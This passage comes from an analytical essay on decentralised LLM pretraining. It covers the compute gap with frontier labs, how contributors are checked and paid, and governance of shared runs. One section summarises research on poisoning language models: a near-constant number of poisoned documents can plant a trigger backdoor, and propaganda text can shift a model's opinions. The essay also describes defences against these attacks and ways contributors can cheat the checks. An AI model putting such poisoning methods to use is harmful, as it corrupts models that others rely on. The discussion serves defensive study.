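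The strongest objection is that an integrated team does not have to be privately owned. Replaying a failed run and changing data and architecture together require one team with authority over one cluster. A public institution or a consortium could employ such a team, and BLOOM's engineers trained their model on a single publicly funded supercomputer. To get daily feedback, it would also have to run a popular service, which is harder but not impossible. Companies would still have the advantage that customers and investors keep paying for larger runs. No collective project has had a budget close to theirs, so it is impossible to tell from the progress of 2026 how much the companies owe to their organisation and how much to their money.

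## Whether pooled projects can gather enough compute to keep pace

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²², assuming six operations per weight per token (two to make a prediction and four to compute the gradient).

The leading labs seldom publish such numbers, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest run up to then, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. This extrapolation is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta data centre could deliver 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ in 100 days.

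Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and perhaps a ten-thousandth of what the largest runs used by the end of 2026.

### When the trends would meet

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. If they kept growing at 20 times a year and the frontier at five, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

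years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(4)

Epoch AI estimated that pooled runs would take five and a half years to catch up, but the gap it gave, roughly 1,000-fold, implies 5.0 years. Rounding probably explains the difference. Consilience, the largest finished run Epoch AI considered, used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule, and Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much. That ratio implies 5.4 years, so pooled runs would catch up in 2031.

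The growth rate is doubtful because it starts from a very small base and includes a one-time step from hobby experiments to funded companies. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest in Epoch AI's range would use about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can finish in under an hour.

Growth has been much slower in the year since then. Had they kept growing 20-fold a year, pooled runs would have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest, used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. So few groups attempt these runs that a single big one could restore the trend. But if the gap is now 10,000-fold, catching up would take 6.6 years even if 20-fold annual growth resumed.

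### How much hardware a network could attract

Bandwidth is unlikely to stop pooled projects from keeping pace. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit values every 100 steps. Epoch AI calculates that halving the bits and sending a quarter of the values would let the same connections support a model eight times larger. A larger model should also be trained on proportionally more text, so the run could use 8² = 64 times the compute. Sending updates while the processors keep working would allow the model size to double again, which would quadruple the compute. Together these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. Nobody has tested the full combination at that size, but Covenant-72B already compresses its messages more than this.

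The processors themselves are scarcer. Epoch AI used two existing networks to judge how many a pooled project might attract.

Folding@home, a protein-simulation project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2020, when many volunteers joined during the pandemic. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. This overstates what the volunteers could have contributed to training a large model, since many of their machines would have been too small or too poorly connected to help.

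Bitcoin is the more ambitious comparison, and Long's favourite. Mining chips cannot train a model, so Epoch AI compared the money invested. It valued the miners' equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough for a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been a record in 2025. But miners invested because the network pays them in coins they can sell at once, whereas a training network has to create something valuable before it has much to share. The $30 billion, built up over years, is also small compared with the $410 billion that four technology companies invested in 2025 alone.

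Enough hardware exists in principle. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and the largest single site had about 300,000, under 2 per cent of the total. A network that borrowed one chip in fifty would match that site. However, the big technology companies own many of those chips, and other owners can rent theirs to labs that pay well.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that pooled runs could grow by a further 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current pace could therefore last three to six years. The second step looks like a mistake. At 20 times a year,

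ln(50) / ln(20) = 1.3 years
ln(5,000) / ln(20) = 2.8 years

Dividing by ln(4) instead gives 2.8 and 6.1 years, which is probably where the longer range came from. But four is the rate at which pooled runs gain on the frontier, and the ceiling is a quantity of hardware that does not depend on the frontier at all. The correction matters because the networks would run out of room well before they caught up:

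| Ceiling | Room to grow | Years at 20 times a year | Frontier's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 50 times | 1.3 | 160 times |
| Bitcoin | 5,000 times | 2.8 | 19 times |

The last column starts from a lead of 1,000. Better chips would raise both ceilings over time, but the labs buy better chips too.

### What is lost by spreading the work

These totals also treat every operation in a pooled run as equal to one in a data centre. DiLoCo's loss of efficiency, a factor of 1.5 for eight nodes, would grow with the network. If each further eightfold increase in nodes cost the same again, n nodes would need

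1.5^(log₈ n) ≈ n^0.195

times as much compute as a single cluster. That is 2.5 times for 100 nodes and 6 times for 10,000. A Bitcoin-sized run on 10,000 nodes would then be worth about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one place, the same as Grok 4.

Extrapolating from eight nodes to 10,000 is a large leap, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of general capability, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained with similar compute at about the same time. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that using up to 14 nodes did not greatly harm the model, though the two models differ in too many other ways for a precise comparison.

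The formula gives a few large nodes a smaller penalty than many small ones. A network that needs the public's gaming computers to reach its target would incur the highest penalty, though splitting the model, as Pluralis does, avoids part of it.

### Would volunteers turn up?

CrowdGPT is a direct appeal to people with spare computers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* (2026) describes a model of 658 million weights, all set to random values, which participants are supposed to train together. Everyone downloads the same file of about a gigabyte and can check that it is identical to the published one. (The page elsewhere gives the size as 502 million weights, which is what the same design would have with GPT-2's smaller vocabulary.)

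Training the model would not require pooled compute, since a single server with eight H100s could do it in about five hours. This assumes the common guideline of 20 tokens per weight, which means training on about 13 billion tokens and using 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The project is more useful as a test of demand, which looks modest so far, with 712 downloads recorded on the page in a month. Downloads are a poor count of participants, since some people only look and some programs download automatically.

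Suppose, though, that each download was a person who ran a high-end gaming card for 100 days without a break, at a realistic 5 × 10¹³ operations a second:

- 712 cards: 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds of Covenant-72B
- 1 million cards: 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4

SETI@home drew about that many people at its peak, so the larger number is not absurd. But SETI@home could use any computer at any hour, while a training run needs powerful graphics cards that stay connected. A 450-watt card running for 100 days uses over 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost its owner well over $100 in most rich countries. People are less willing to donate computing power when it adds noticeably to their electricity bill, so a network of this size would almost certainly have to pay them.

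Community projects may have to compete with companies for spare gaming hardware. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train on Their Idle PCs* (2026) describes a plan in which Microsoft would use this hardware and might reward its owners. The patent may not lead to a product, but Microsoft already has a relationship with millions of gamers, and a new network would have to build its own.

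### Companies can use the same methods

Google DeepMind has kept developing DiLoCo for its own purposes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version that splits a training run across separate "islands" of chips. The islands exchange updates without waiting for each other, so if one fails, the others continue and it can rejoin later. The team trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

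In simulations with eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. When the simulated hardware failed often, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional method. In real tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was only slightly lower, at 64.1 per cent instead of 64.4.

Douillard also reports that chips of different generations and speeds can share a run, and that the method can draw on unused compute "wherever it sits". Supporters of open networks make the same argument for pooling strangers' computers, but Google can use the method on machines it already owns, without recruiting anyone or worrying about sabotage.

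A company with enough money can avoid compressing its updates altogether. Epoch AI worked through a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's, split between 23 sites in the eastern United States. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect them in a ring. The model would have 72 trillion weights, of which each token would use 4 trillion:

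- Number of updates: 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per update ≈ 1.8 million
- Time per update, to finish in 100 days: about 4.8 seconds
- Time to exchange gradients: 72 trillion values × 16 bits ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Sending the signal around the ring adds about 0.02 seconds, so synchronising at every step would lengthen the run by at most 5 per cent. Limited bandwidth shapes every volunteer project, but a large company could address it with about $410 million of fibre and switches, which would add less than 1 per cent to the roughly $240 billion cost of the buildings and processors.

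According to Epoch AI, Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a model of 340 billion weights on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service, open to smaller customers, that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single giant campuses where they can get the power, because separate sites need more permits and give a training run more ways to fail.

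Better methods for training over long distances make pooled runs possible, but they also help the labs, which might otherwise have had to stop growing when local power ran out.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A project could trail badly in compute and still produce a model that is nearly as good. Open-weight models are often offered as proof, and their results are impressive. For each major release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The lag is the number of days between that date and the day the open weights came out:

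| Model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, 29 days after its weights came out. It scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer.

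Other measures give a similar answer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their limit was doubling every 5.5 months:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

A lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability. METR estimated in November that the limit on task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind would manage tasks less than half as long as those the leading model can complete.

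In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was written. But they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the paid programming work that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Most open-weight models come from single companies

None of the five models in Raschka's comparison came from a pooled project. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases since 2023, and these also came from companies, including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI. It separately lists groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI among developers that also publish their data and code.

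Companies have the compute, and some have good commercial reasons to give a model away. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay as one of the clearest explanations of these reasons. Zuckerberg argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so a free release cost it little, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed system. Such reasons can change with a company's strategy, and a community that relies on the releases has no say in that.

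Measured the same way, pooled pretraining is much further behind. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, itself an open model, but came out 32 months later.

Mozilla cites a Swiss consortium that published the weights, data and training code of its model, Apertus. The model was trained on a public institution's own supercomputer. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13 times Covenant-72B's total. For a collective that wants more compute soon, persuading a government to lend a supercomputer looks more promising than recruiting thousands of computer owners.

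### Distillation

Distillation offers a cheaper way to catch up. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, answer many questions, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. If the teacher's weights are open, the student can also learn from the probability q that the teacher gives to every possible next token v:

loss = −Σ q(v) · log p(v)

Here p is the student's probability. Ordinary text gives the student only the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were reasonable.

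In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how much compute can be saved by training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It used R1, its reasoning model, to prepare about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on them. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning instead.

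A teacher model's answers, like the attempts in reinforcement learning, are easy to generate on many people's machines. Prime Intellect has already organised such a project, SYNTHETIC-2, to produce training data.

But distillation needs a teacher model, and somebody has to pay to train it. A student that only imitates its teacher will usually stay behind it, although it can improve further if developers add reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The labs can also make copying harder by forbidding it, as OpenAI's terms do, or by hiding their models' reasoning. Using an open-weight teacher avoids most of these obstacles, but the collective then starts a few months behind. Any company can also distil the same teacher with more compute, so distillation is more useful to a collective for staying near the frontier than for competing for the lead.

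### What would settle the question

The next year should provide a fairly clear test of whether pooled projects can keep pace. If the compute used in pooled runs again grows 20-fold a year, starting from Covenant-72B's total, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP should appear around March 2027. Finishing it in 100 days would take some 1,700 B200s working at once at 30 per cent of their rated speed. That is more than 200 nodes of the kind Covenant AI required, compared with at most 20 in Covenant-72B's training rounds.

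A run of that size would show that the owners exist and that the software can coordinate them, but not how much quality is lost by spreading the training across many nodes. Repeating the whole run in a single cluster for comparison would be expensive. Training a model of one billion weights with 10, 100 and 500 nodes would still show whether the loss of quality keeps growing with the number of nodes, as Epoch AI's extrapolation implies. If it levels off, adding contributors is worthwhile; otherwise, a network would do better to seek a few large partners.

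The hardest thing to predict is how many machine owners will join at a given price. Organisers could learn a lot by publishing how many machines stay after the first month and how that number changes with payment.

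## How to check contributions and pay for them

Payment brings in people who want the money without doing the work. Running every job twice, as SETI@home did, would double the cost of training, and two honest machines might still disagree slightly, because GPUs round numbers in different ways. An open project needs cheaper checks, and it has several problems to guard against:

- Contributors may send random numbers, an old update or a copy of somebody else's work.
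- A faulty or hostile machine may send an update that damages the model.
- Someone may supply poisoned data, meaning text written to teach the model unwanted behaviour.
- One person may register as many contributors to gain extra pay or influence.
- People may benefit from the finished model without contributing anything.

### Gauntlet: paying for improvement

Covenant AI's scoring system, Gauntlet, tests whether each update makes the model better. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain how it works. A validator, which is a computer with its own copy of the current model, repeats these steps every round:

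1. It runs quick checks on many contributors. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each contributor also sends a few of its weights, which show whether its copy of the model is more than about three steps out of date.
2. It picks a few contributors at random and measures the model's loss on random training text before and after applying each one's update.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that contributor for the round.
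4. It ranks the contributors it has just tested and adjusts their long-term ratings.
5. It combines the results into a final score, sets each contributor's payment, and selects the updates with the highest scores for merging.

An update Δ earns this loss score on a sample of text D:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights and β a small step size. If an update lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.49, it scores 0.01.

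The assigned text helps reveal copying. Contributors who trained on their own text should improve the model more on that text than on random text, whereas a copied update should help about equally on both. Gauntlet keeps a running average, μ, which moves towards +1 when the model improves more on the assigned text and towards −1 when it improves more on the random text. An honest contributor who passes 80 per cent of these comparisons has a μ that settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a copier passes about half and settles near zero. Failing a quick check also cuts μ by a quarter. The final score is μ multiplied by the long-term rating, so copying earns very little.

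The ratings use OpenSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games. They compare contributors within the same round because loss scores vary so much between rounds that a contributor tested in a good round could look better than an equally good one tested in a bad round.

Posing as many contributors is also harder, because every identity receives its own text to train on. The payment rule discourages it further by squaring each final score s, measured from the lowest one:

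share = (s − s_min)² / Σ (s_j − s_min)²

Someone with ten GPUs could register them as one contributor or as ten. A single registration pays better only if it scores more than √10 ≈ 3.2 times as high as each GPU would alone, with scores measured from the lowest. One loophole seems to remain, because the owner of two identities could train one update on both assigned texts and submit it twice with small changes. Both submissions would pass the comparison and get the higher rating that comes from training on twice as much text.

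Gauntlet also limits how far one update can move the model. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled the updates relative to their median norm, where the norm is an update's overall size. Suppose four updates have sizes 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a fifth has size 1,000. The median size is 1.0, so the system can shrink the fifth update to match the others. The mean would be a poor reference because the fifth update raises it to about 200.

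Gauntlet's first live run trained a model of 1.2 billion weights. It scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained model, and 59.2 on ARC-Easy, where the conventional model scored 58.9. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much text the contributors processed. The Gauntlet model's loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, which suggests that payment led contributors to process extra text or tune their settings. In simulations, the ratings also distinguished a normal contributor from one who processed twice the usual amount of text and from one who was three steps behind. The simulations tested effort and delay, which are easier to detect than a determined attack.

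On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round of the Covenant-72B run, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. It had room for 20, so it was probably rejecting some for poor quality and not only for lack of space.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one very bad update can do harm before its sender's score falls. Contributors also have to trust the validators. In the first version, the validator that had put up the most cryptocurrency as a guarantee chose which updates everyone would merge.

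### Pluralis: screening machines on entry

Gauntlet needs a validator that can run the whole model. Contributors to Pluralis-8B each held only a few layers, and Pluralis concentrated on checking machines before they joined. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service, the Authorizer, which can check four things:

- The machine has enough memory, bandwidth and speed for its job.
- It runs an unmodified copy of the official software.
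- Other machines can reach it.
- It belongs to an identified account that the organisers can ban.

The Authorizer gives each accepted machine a signed credential containing the machine's public key and an expiry date. Other machines can verify the signature without contacting Pluralis each time. A stolen credential is useless without the matching private key. Pluralis can expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

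This keeps out weak hardware and unregistered strangers, but Avraham and colleagues write that the operator has no direct way to confirm that a machine is doing its work after it joins. The official software shuts itself down when it detects invalid gradients, but altered software might not shut down. Pluralis also gives each machine influence over the averaged weights in proportion to the number of samples it has processed, so a machine that could exaggerate its count would gain influence.

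The public run did not test these defences severely. The Authorizer rejected 3.3 million requests to join, mostly for lack of space. Under half a per cent failed for reasons such as modified software, an outdated version or an unreachable machine.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes a way to check machines that have already joined such a run, and reports F1 scores above 90 per cent at detecting attacks that disrupt training. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A system that caught 90 of 100 attackers and wrongly accused 10 honest machines would score 90 per cent. Attacks that don't disrupt training may be harder to catch.

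A more direct method is to repeat some of the work. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a validator re-runs part of a contributor's training and pays a fixed amount for each unit processed. The check works only if the contributor follows a reproducible recipe, so it discourages the tuning that Gauntlet rewards.

### TOPLOC: checking generated text

In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, contributors sent text for reinforcement learning. An obvious way to cheat was to write it with a smaller, cheaper model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a way to check which model wrote a text without generating it again:

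1. As the model writes, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest values in its last hidden layer, the signals from which it predicts the next token. It does this every 32 tokens and compresses each record to 258 bytes.
2. The validator runs the finished text through the correct model and calculates the same values.
3. It accepts the text if the two sets are close enough.

The validator can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, but the contributor's machine had to generate them one at a time. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that checking the text is up to 100 times faster than generating it.

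The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. It accepts a result if no more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Running the model honestly on different GPUs and software altered at most 28 exponents. Secretly changing the model's instructions altered at least 67, and substituting another model altered at least 125, so the method made no mistakes in these tests.

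A contributor could still write the text with a small model and use the large one only to calculate the record. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token, since a weaker model often produces tokens to which the stronger one assigns low probability. They also required each answer to reach a natural end or the maximum length, because stopping early saves work. The software used each machine's address and the current step to choose its problems, so nobody could pick easy ones. Validators examined a random selection of submissions, usually within a minute, and contributors whose work failed faced a penalty and expulsion.

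TOPLOC has trouble detecting small changes to a prompt or a slightly fine-tuned model. Contributors' machines also ran the tests that decided whether generated code was correct, and one of the checks confirmed only that reported rewards lay within an allowed range, which alone would not catch a machine that marked a wrong answer as right. There has also been little experience with contributors who stand to gain from cheating. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study of attacks on this kind of training, reports no known active system that paid its contributors.

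### Making cheating unprofitable

A project can check only some of the work if it also takes a deposit. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system in which providers lose part of their deposit when a check fails. Let R be the reward, L the deposit lost, C the cost of honest training, p the chance of catching a cheat and f the chance of rejecting honest work by mistake. If cheating costs nothing, the expected earnings are

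honest: (1 − f)R − fL − C
cheating: (1 − p)R − pL

Honest work pays better than cheating when (p − f)(R + L) > C, where p is the share of cheats caught, f is the share of honest work wrongly rejected, R is the reward, L is the deposit lost on rejection and C is the cost of training. If training costs $100 and the checks catch 30 per cent of cheats and wrongly reject 1 per cent of honest work, R + L must exceed $345. A $120 reward therefore needs a deposit of at least $225. A deposit almost twice the reward would exclude many of the people an open project hopes to attract, and it would not stop a saboteur who is willing to lose the money.

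Some ways of turning scores into payments can also reward participants who contribute little or nothing. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) warns that participants can sometimes collect payments by always sending very small gradients. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compared rewards based on quality with a more private pass-or-fail rule, using a tiny image model and 30 participants, five of them dishonest. Late in training, random noise regularly passed and earned as much as honest work. A project that hides detailed scores to protect its members' privacy may therefore pay free riders.

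### Poisoned data

None of these checks on computation can show whether the training text is safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

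So a project cannot rely on a bigger dataset to dilute this kind of attack, at least at the sizes tested. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Poison that shifts a model's general opinions seems to depend more on its share of the data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added slanted public discussions to the training text. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, they raised a 65-million-weight model's preference for the favoured side from 55.3 to 73.9 per cent. At 0.001 per cent of the tokens, the preference was 58.3 per cent. Fine-tuning removed about 60 per cent of the effect at the higher dose, and over 85 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

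Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage to a model's general quality. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, then the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Simple theories give a = 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues propose an explanation in which a is below 2, so small amounts of poison do more harm than the simple theories predict. If a were 1, for example, halving the poison would only halve the damage.

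Single labs also risk training on poisoned text, because they use web pages that anyone can write. Open projects give attackers another way to add it. A contributor to a Gauntlet run could train on poisoned text along with the assigned text. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, so the validator would have no reason to reject it. In federated training, the organisers cannot read the partners' data.

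Participants can inspect updates for signs of a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a shared model by exchanging adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Its method, CHORUS, lets each participant reject suspicious adapters before merging. CHORUS reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63 per cent to at most 2.2 per cent. This is encouraging for small groups of institutions, but pretraining updates change far more weights and may be harder to inspect.

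### What is one contribution worth?

Honest contributions can still differ greatly in value. One way to price them is by marginal contribution, which is how much worse the result would be if that contributor left. This method gives strange prices when contributions overlap.

Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 6, and C holds different data worth 4, so the combined data is worth 10. If A leaves, B still supplies the same data, so A's marginal contribution is zero. B's is also zero for the same reason, and C's is 4. A project that paid by marginal contribution would pay out only 4 of the 10 and give nothing to the two people who supplied the most valuable data.

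The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging each person's marginal contribution over every order in which the group could have formed:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The shares always add up to the total, and people with identical contributions receive equal shares. But the method assumes that each participant is registered only once. If A registers a copy of itself, three identities split the 6 and get 2 each. A's owner collects 4 instead of 3, and B drops from 3 to 2, although the project gains nothing. With nine identities, the owner would collect 5.4. Shapley payments therefore need a reliable way to detect duplicate identities and data.

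Gauntlet has a related weakness because it measures each update as if that update had arrived first. With the same figures, it would credit A and B with 6 each, so it needs the assigned text to catch copies.

### Tracing data in a large model

An exact Shapley calculation needs to know what every possible group could have achieved. With 20 contributors there are 2²⁰, or about a million, groups, and each would need its own training run. Data attribution tries to estimate the effect of particular data without retraining. A simple version compares gradients. If one training step on document z has step size η, it changes the loss on a test question q by about

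−η · (g_q · g_z)

where g_q and g_z are the gradients for the question and the document. The document helps if the two point in similar directions.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a more elaborate method, influence functions, on models with up to 52 billion weights. They found passages that seemed to have affected particular answers, but they searched only a sample of the training data. Methods like this can also help developers choose what to train on. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes LimaCost, which values data by its effect on the model's weights. A model trained on a small set of examples chosen with LimaCost learned to follow instructions better than one trained on a huge unfiltered set.

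Attribution is much less suitable for calculating wages. The result depends on which test questions the project chooses, so a document about car repair is worth nothing on a test of poetry. Two paraphrases of the same article may each receive full credit. Errors that hardly affect a developer's choice among millions of documents matter a great deal to people whose income depends on them. For now, projects would do better to pay for large collections and let each group of contributors agree on how to divide the money, as Vana's data pools do.

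Paying an equal amount for every token needs no attribution, but it makes most payments very small. FineWeb, the web collection behind Pluralis-8B's training text, contains 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer divided $10 billion equally among them. The author of 130,000 tokens, about as many as in a 100,000-word book, would receive

130,000 ÷ 15 trillion × $10 billion ≈ $87

Someone who had written 1,000 words of forum posts would receive about 87 cents, and finding and paying them might cost more than that.

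### Tokens, wages, access and recognition

Wages are the simplest reward. The contributor knows the rate in advance, and the project bears the risk that the model fails. Wages suit work that is quick to check, such as writing examples or generating text, but the project needs money to pay them before it has a product.

Paying contributors in cryptocurrency tokens lets a project start with less cash, and Gauntlet can adjust the payments automatically every round. But contributors bear more of the risk, because their pay depends on what the tokens later sell for.

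Owners of home computers also have to pay for electricity. A gaming card that draws 450 watts costs 9 cents an hour to run at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its earnings depend on the price of computing in data centres. Suppose a B200 rents for $3 an hour. A gaming card does about 7 per cent as much work, which would be worth 22 cents. If pooling lowers its efficiency to 63 per cent, as in Pluralis-8B, that falls to 14 cents. After electricity, the owner makes 5 cents an hour, or $1.20 a day. With electricity at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner loses 4 cents an hour.

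Many of the machines that joined Pluralis-8B were probably professional or rented servers, which also suggests that idle home computers are not the main source of supply. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a gaming PC, and by the end the most common GPU was the L40S, a data-centre card.

Electricity would still be a minor expense for the organiser. Running 60 such cards for five weeks would cost about $4,500 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would be harder to match what a good server could earn elsewhere.

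Access to the finished model is a useful reward only if other people cannot get it free. Covenant AI published its model's weights for anyone to download, so its contributors have no advantage as users. In a federated group, a member can take the shared model while keeping its best data to itself, which *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* calls "knowledge hoarding". The group could give more access to members that contribute more, but this would penalise small hospitals and others that need the model because they have little data.

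Recognition, such as Aya's published quality scores, costs almost nothing and has worked well for volunteers. Pluralis also showed contributors their scores and rankings, and contributors returned for another turn from 106 of the 208 internet addresses it admitted, though they may also have hoped for a future payment. Recognition is most likely to be enough when someone gives an hour of writing or a spare GPU, and least likely when a contributor needs a server with eight B200s.

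## Who decides and who owns the result

Contributors to a shared model may care as much about who controls it as about what they earn. Control is harder to share in a training run than in most volunteer projects, because everyone has to work on the same model and training another one is expensive.

### One run, one set of decisions

Programmers who disagree can often each get what they want. One can build a new feature on a private copy of the code while the others carry on, and the group can decide months later whether to include it. If they never agree, the feature can remain available as an optional add-on.

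A training run leaves much less room for this. Averaging two copies of a model makes sense only if each weight does the same job in both, so the nodes need the same architecture, the same way of dividing text into tokens and the same starting weights. In Pluralis-8B, every contributor worked on one 32-layer design, with one dataset and one training schedule. According to Avraham and colleagues, the Authorizer assigned each machine to whichever stage was short of capacity, so contributors could not choose which layers to hold.

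Contributors can train on different texts, as the partners in Project Tapestry do, but merging blends the results, so people who want a model trained without social media posts cannot get one just by leaving the posts out of their own share. Releasing the model is also a joint decision, because if one member publishes the weights, they become public for everybody, and this cannot be undone.

BigScience delegated as many decisions as it could, letting small groups of participants choose languages and sources. But every working group had to accept a single architecture, because the computing grant covered only one large model.

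### Copying code is cheap, but copying a run is not

People who lose an argument in an open-source software project can copy the code and continue under another name, which programmers call forking. Both groups then have the complete program. Few projects split, but the possibility gives their leaders a reason to listen to objections. Companies sometimes give up control voluntarily, as Meta did in 2022 with PyTorch, its widely used software for building neural networks. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes open governance as a way to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards.

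Pluralis' *A Third Path* argues that the leading open-weight models offer nothing similar. Outsiders cannot see the data behind Meta's Llama or take part in building the next version, and even with the data and code they would need millions of dollars for a new run. The cost depends heavily on scale. With B200s that rent for $3 an hour and run at 30 per cent of their rated speed, repeating two of the runs discussed earlier would cost roughly:

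- Covenant-72B: 200,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000
- Grok 4: 200 million GPU-hours, or $600 million

Splitting a group also divides its computers. Suppose 20 equal nodes could train the next model in 100 days, but eight leave after a disagreement about data. The eight would need 250 days to train a model of the same size, and the remaining twelve would need 167. Because a split slows everyone down, a member with many machines can get its way by threatening to leave.

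People who dislike how an open-weight model answers can often change that themselves, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. Choices about architecture or pretraining data are harder to undo.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

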